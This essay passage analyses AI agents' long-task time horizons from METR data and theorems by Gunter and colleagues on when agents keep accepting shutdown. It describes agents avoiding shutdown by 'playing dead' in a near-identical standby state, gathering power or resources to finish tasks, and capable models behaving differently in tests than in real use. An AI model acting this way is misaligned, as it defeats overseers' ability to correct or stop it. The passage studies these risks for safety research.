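To be useful, agents increasingly need to work for a long time without supervision. A customer who gives an agent a week of programming wants little goal drift and few inconsistent errors. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) says that developers may deliberately modify their models to produce highly agentic characters, because agency is useful. Customers and developers can select for consistency in this way even if the agent doesn't want to become more consistent, or has no goal at the start.

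The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and put models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in the original plot, and the update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, shows that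 some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier measurements, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

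Longer horizons do limit lapses, but only those that ruin the work. If a model completes half of its attempts at tasks of a certain length, at most half of those attempts can contain such a lapse, but they can contain any number of lapses that the model recovers from. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. An agent that gets better at recovering can complete longer tasks without lapsing any less often. In the worked model, recoverable lapses also do the least to prevent an agent from gaining power.

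METR's time horizon doesn't measure goal-directedness, because it combines what an agent can do with how fully it tries. Suppose one agent can do 54% of a set of tasks and always follows through, while another can do 90% but follows through only 60% of the time. Both complete 54% of the tasks. The time horizon isn't designed to distinguish them, but Everitt and colleagues' score would, because it compares an agent's performance with what its abilities allow.

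METR's data suggest that many of the failures occurred because GPT-5 lacked the ability to do the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every failure were instead an independent lapse, with a 50% chance of one on each attempt, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

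A high score is also weak evidence of which goals the agent would pursue if nobody assigned it one. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. Unlike outcome devaluation, the tasks don't test whether an agent abandons a goal that has lost its value. Opportunities to gain power in the outside world are rarely as well defined as these tasks. Newsroom America reports that models still do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

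Selection for long tasks needn't produce power-seeking. Customers don't want an agent that takes another department's credits to finish a job. In the OLMo-3 study, the rate of instrumental answers fell during training that rewarded correct solutions. Training could make an agent both more persistent and more obedient. The danger is that developers may never find out how an agent obtained what it needed, even though they can easily check whether it finished the task.

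### Accepting shutdown after small changes

An agent that accepts shutdown might stop accepting it after small changes in its circumstances. Gunter and colleagues prove two theorems about when it will continue to accept shutdown despite such changes. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process with a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave once it enters, such as being off or having handed control to people.

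Their first theorem is about agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy that comes within ε of the best possible value reaches a safe state within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible value reaches a safe state within N + 1 steps on average. Environments count as similar if their states give similar rewards and lead to similar states.

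The theorem also requires that no other state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one, and it fails without that condition. Suppose somebody replaces the off state with a standby mode that is almost identical, except that the machine can choose an action with a tiny chance of waking it up. However small the change, if the machine has something to gain by waking, every nearly optimal policy now avoids shutdown for good. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to behaviour seen in simulated organisms.

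This theorem does not apply to a machine that shuts down only from habit. It assumes that every nearly optimal policy includes shutting down, but this machine's best policy is to stay on. The more fully it pursued its goal, the less often it would shut down.

The second theorem doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so it does cover habits. It concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights don't change, and it represents each situation by the model's internal activity. The model's behaviour must vary smoothly with that activity, with a limit on how sharply it can respond. If the environment then changes by a small enough amount, the fall in the probability of eventually reaching a safe state is less than the size of the change multiplied by

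1/(1 − λ) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] × number of safe states

λ measures how slowly the agent approaches shutdown. If the agent has the same chance of shutting down at every step, λ is its chance of continuing at each step. With one safe state and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 2 × 3 = 6, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability by less than 0.006. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100 and the limit for the same change is about 10, which is useless because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The guarantee is much stronger for agents that shut down promptly.

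It also does not cover an agent that has had more training or removed its own habits, because its policy has changed. Neither theorem rules out an agent that resists for a while, does some damage and then shuts down. Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their results allow may be too small to matter in practice. They expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because a more capable model can better tell a test from real use. Its internal activity will then differ more between the two, and good behaviour in the test will guarantee less about what it does afterwards.
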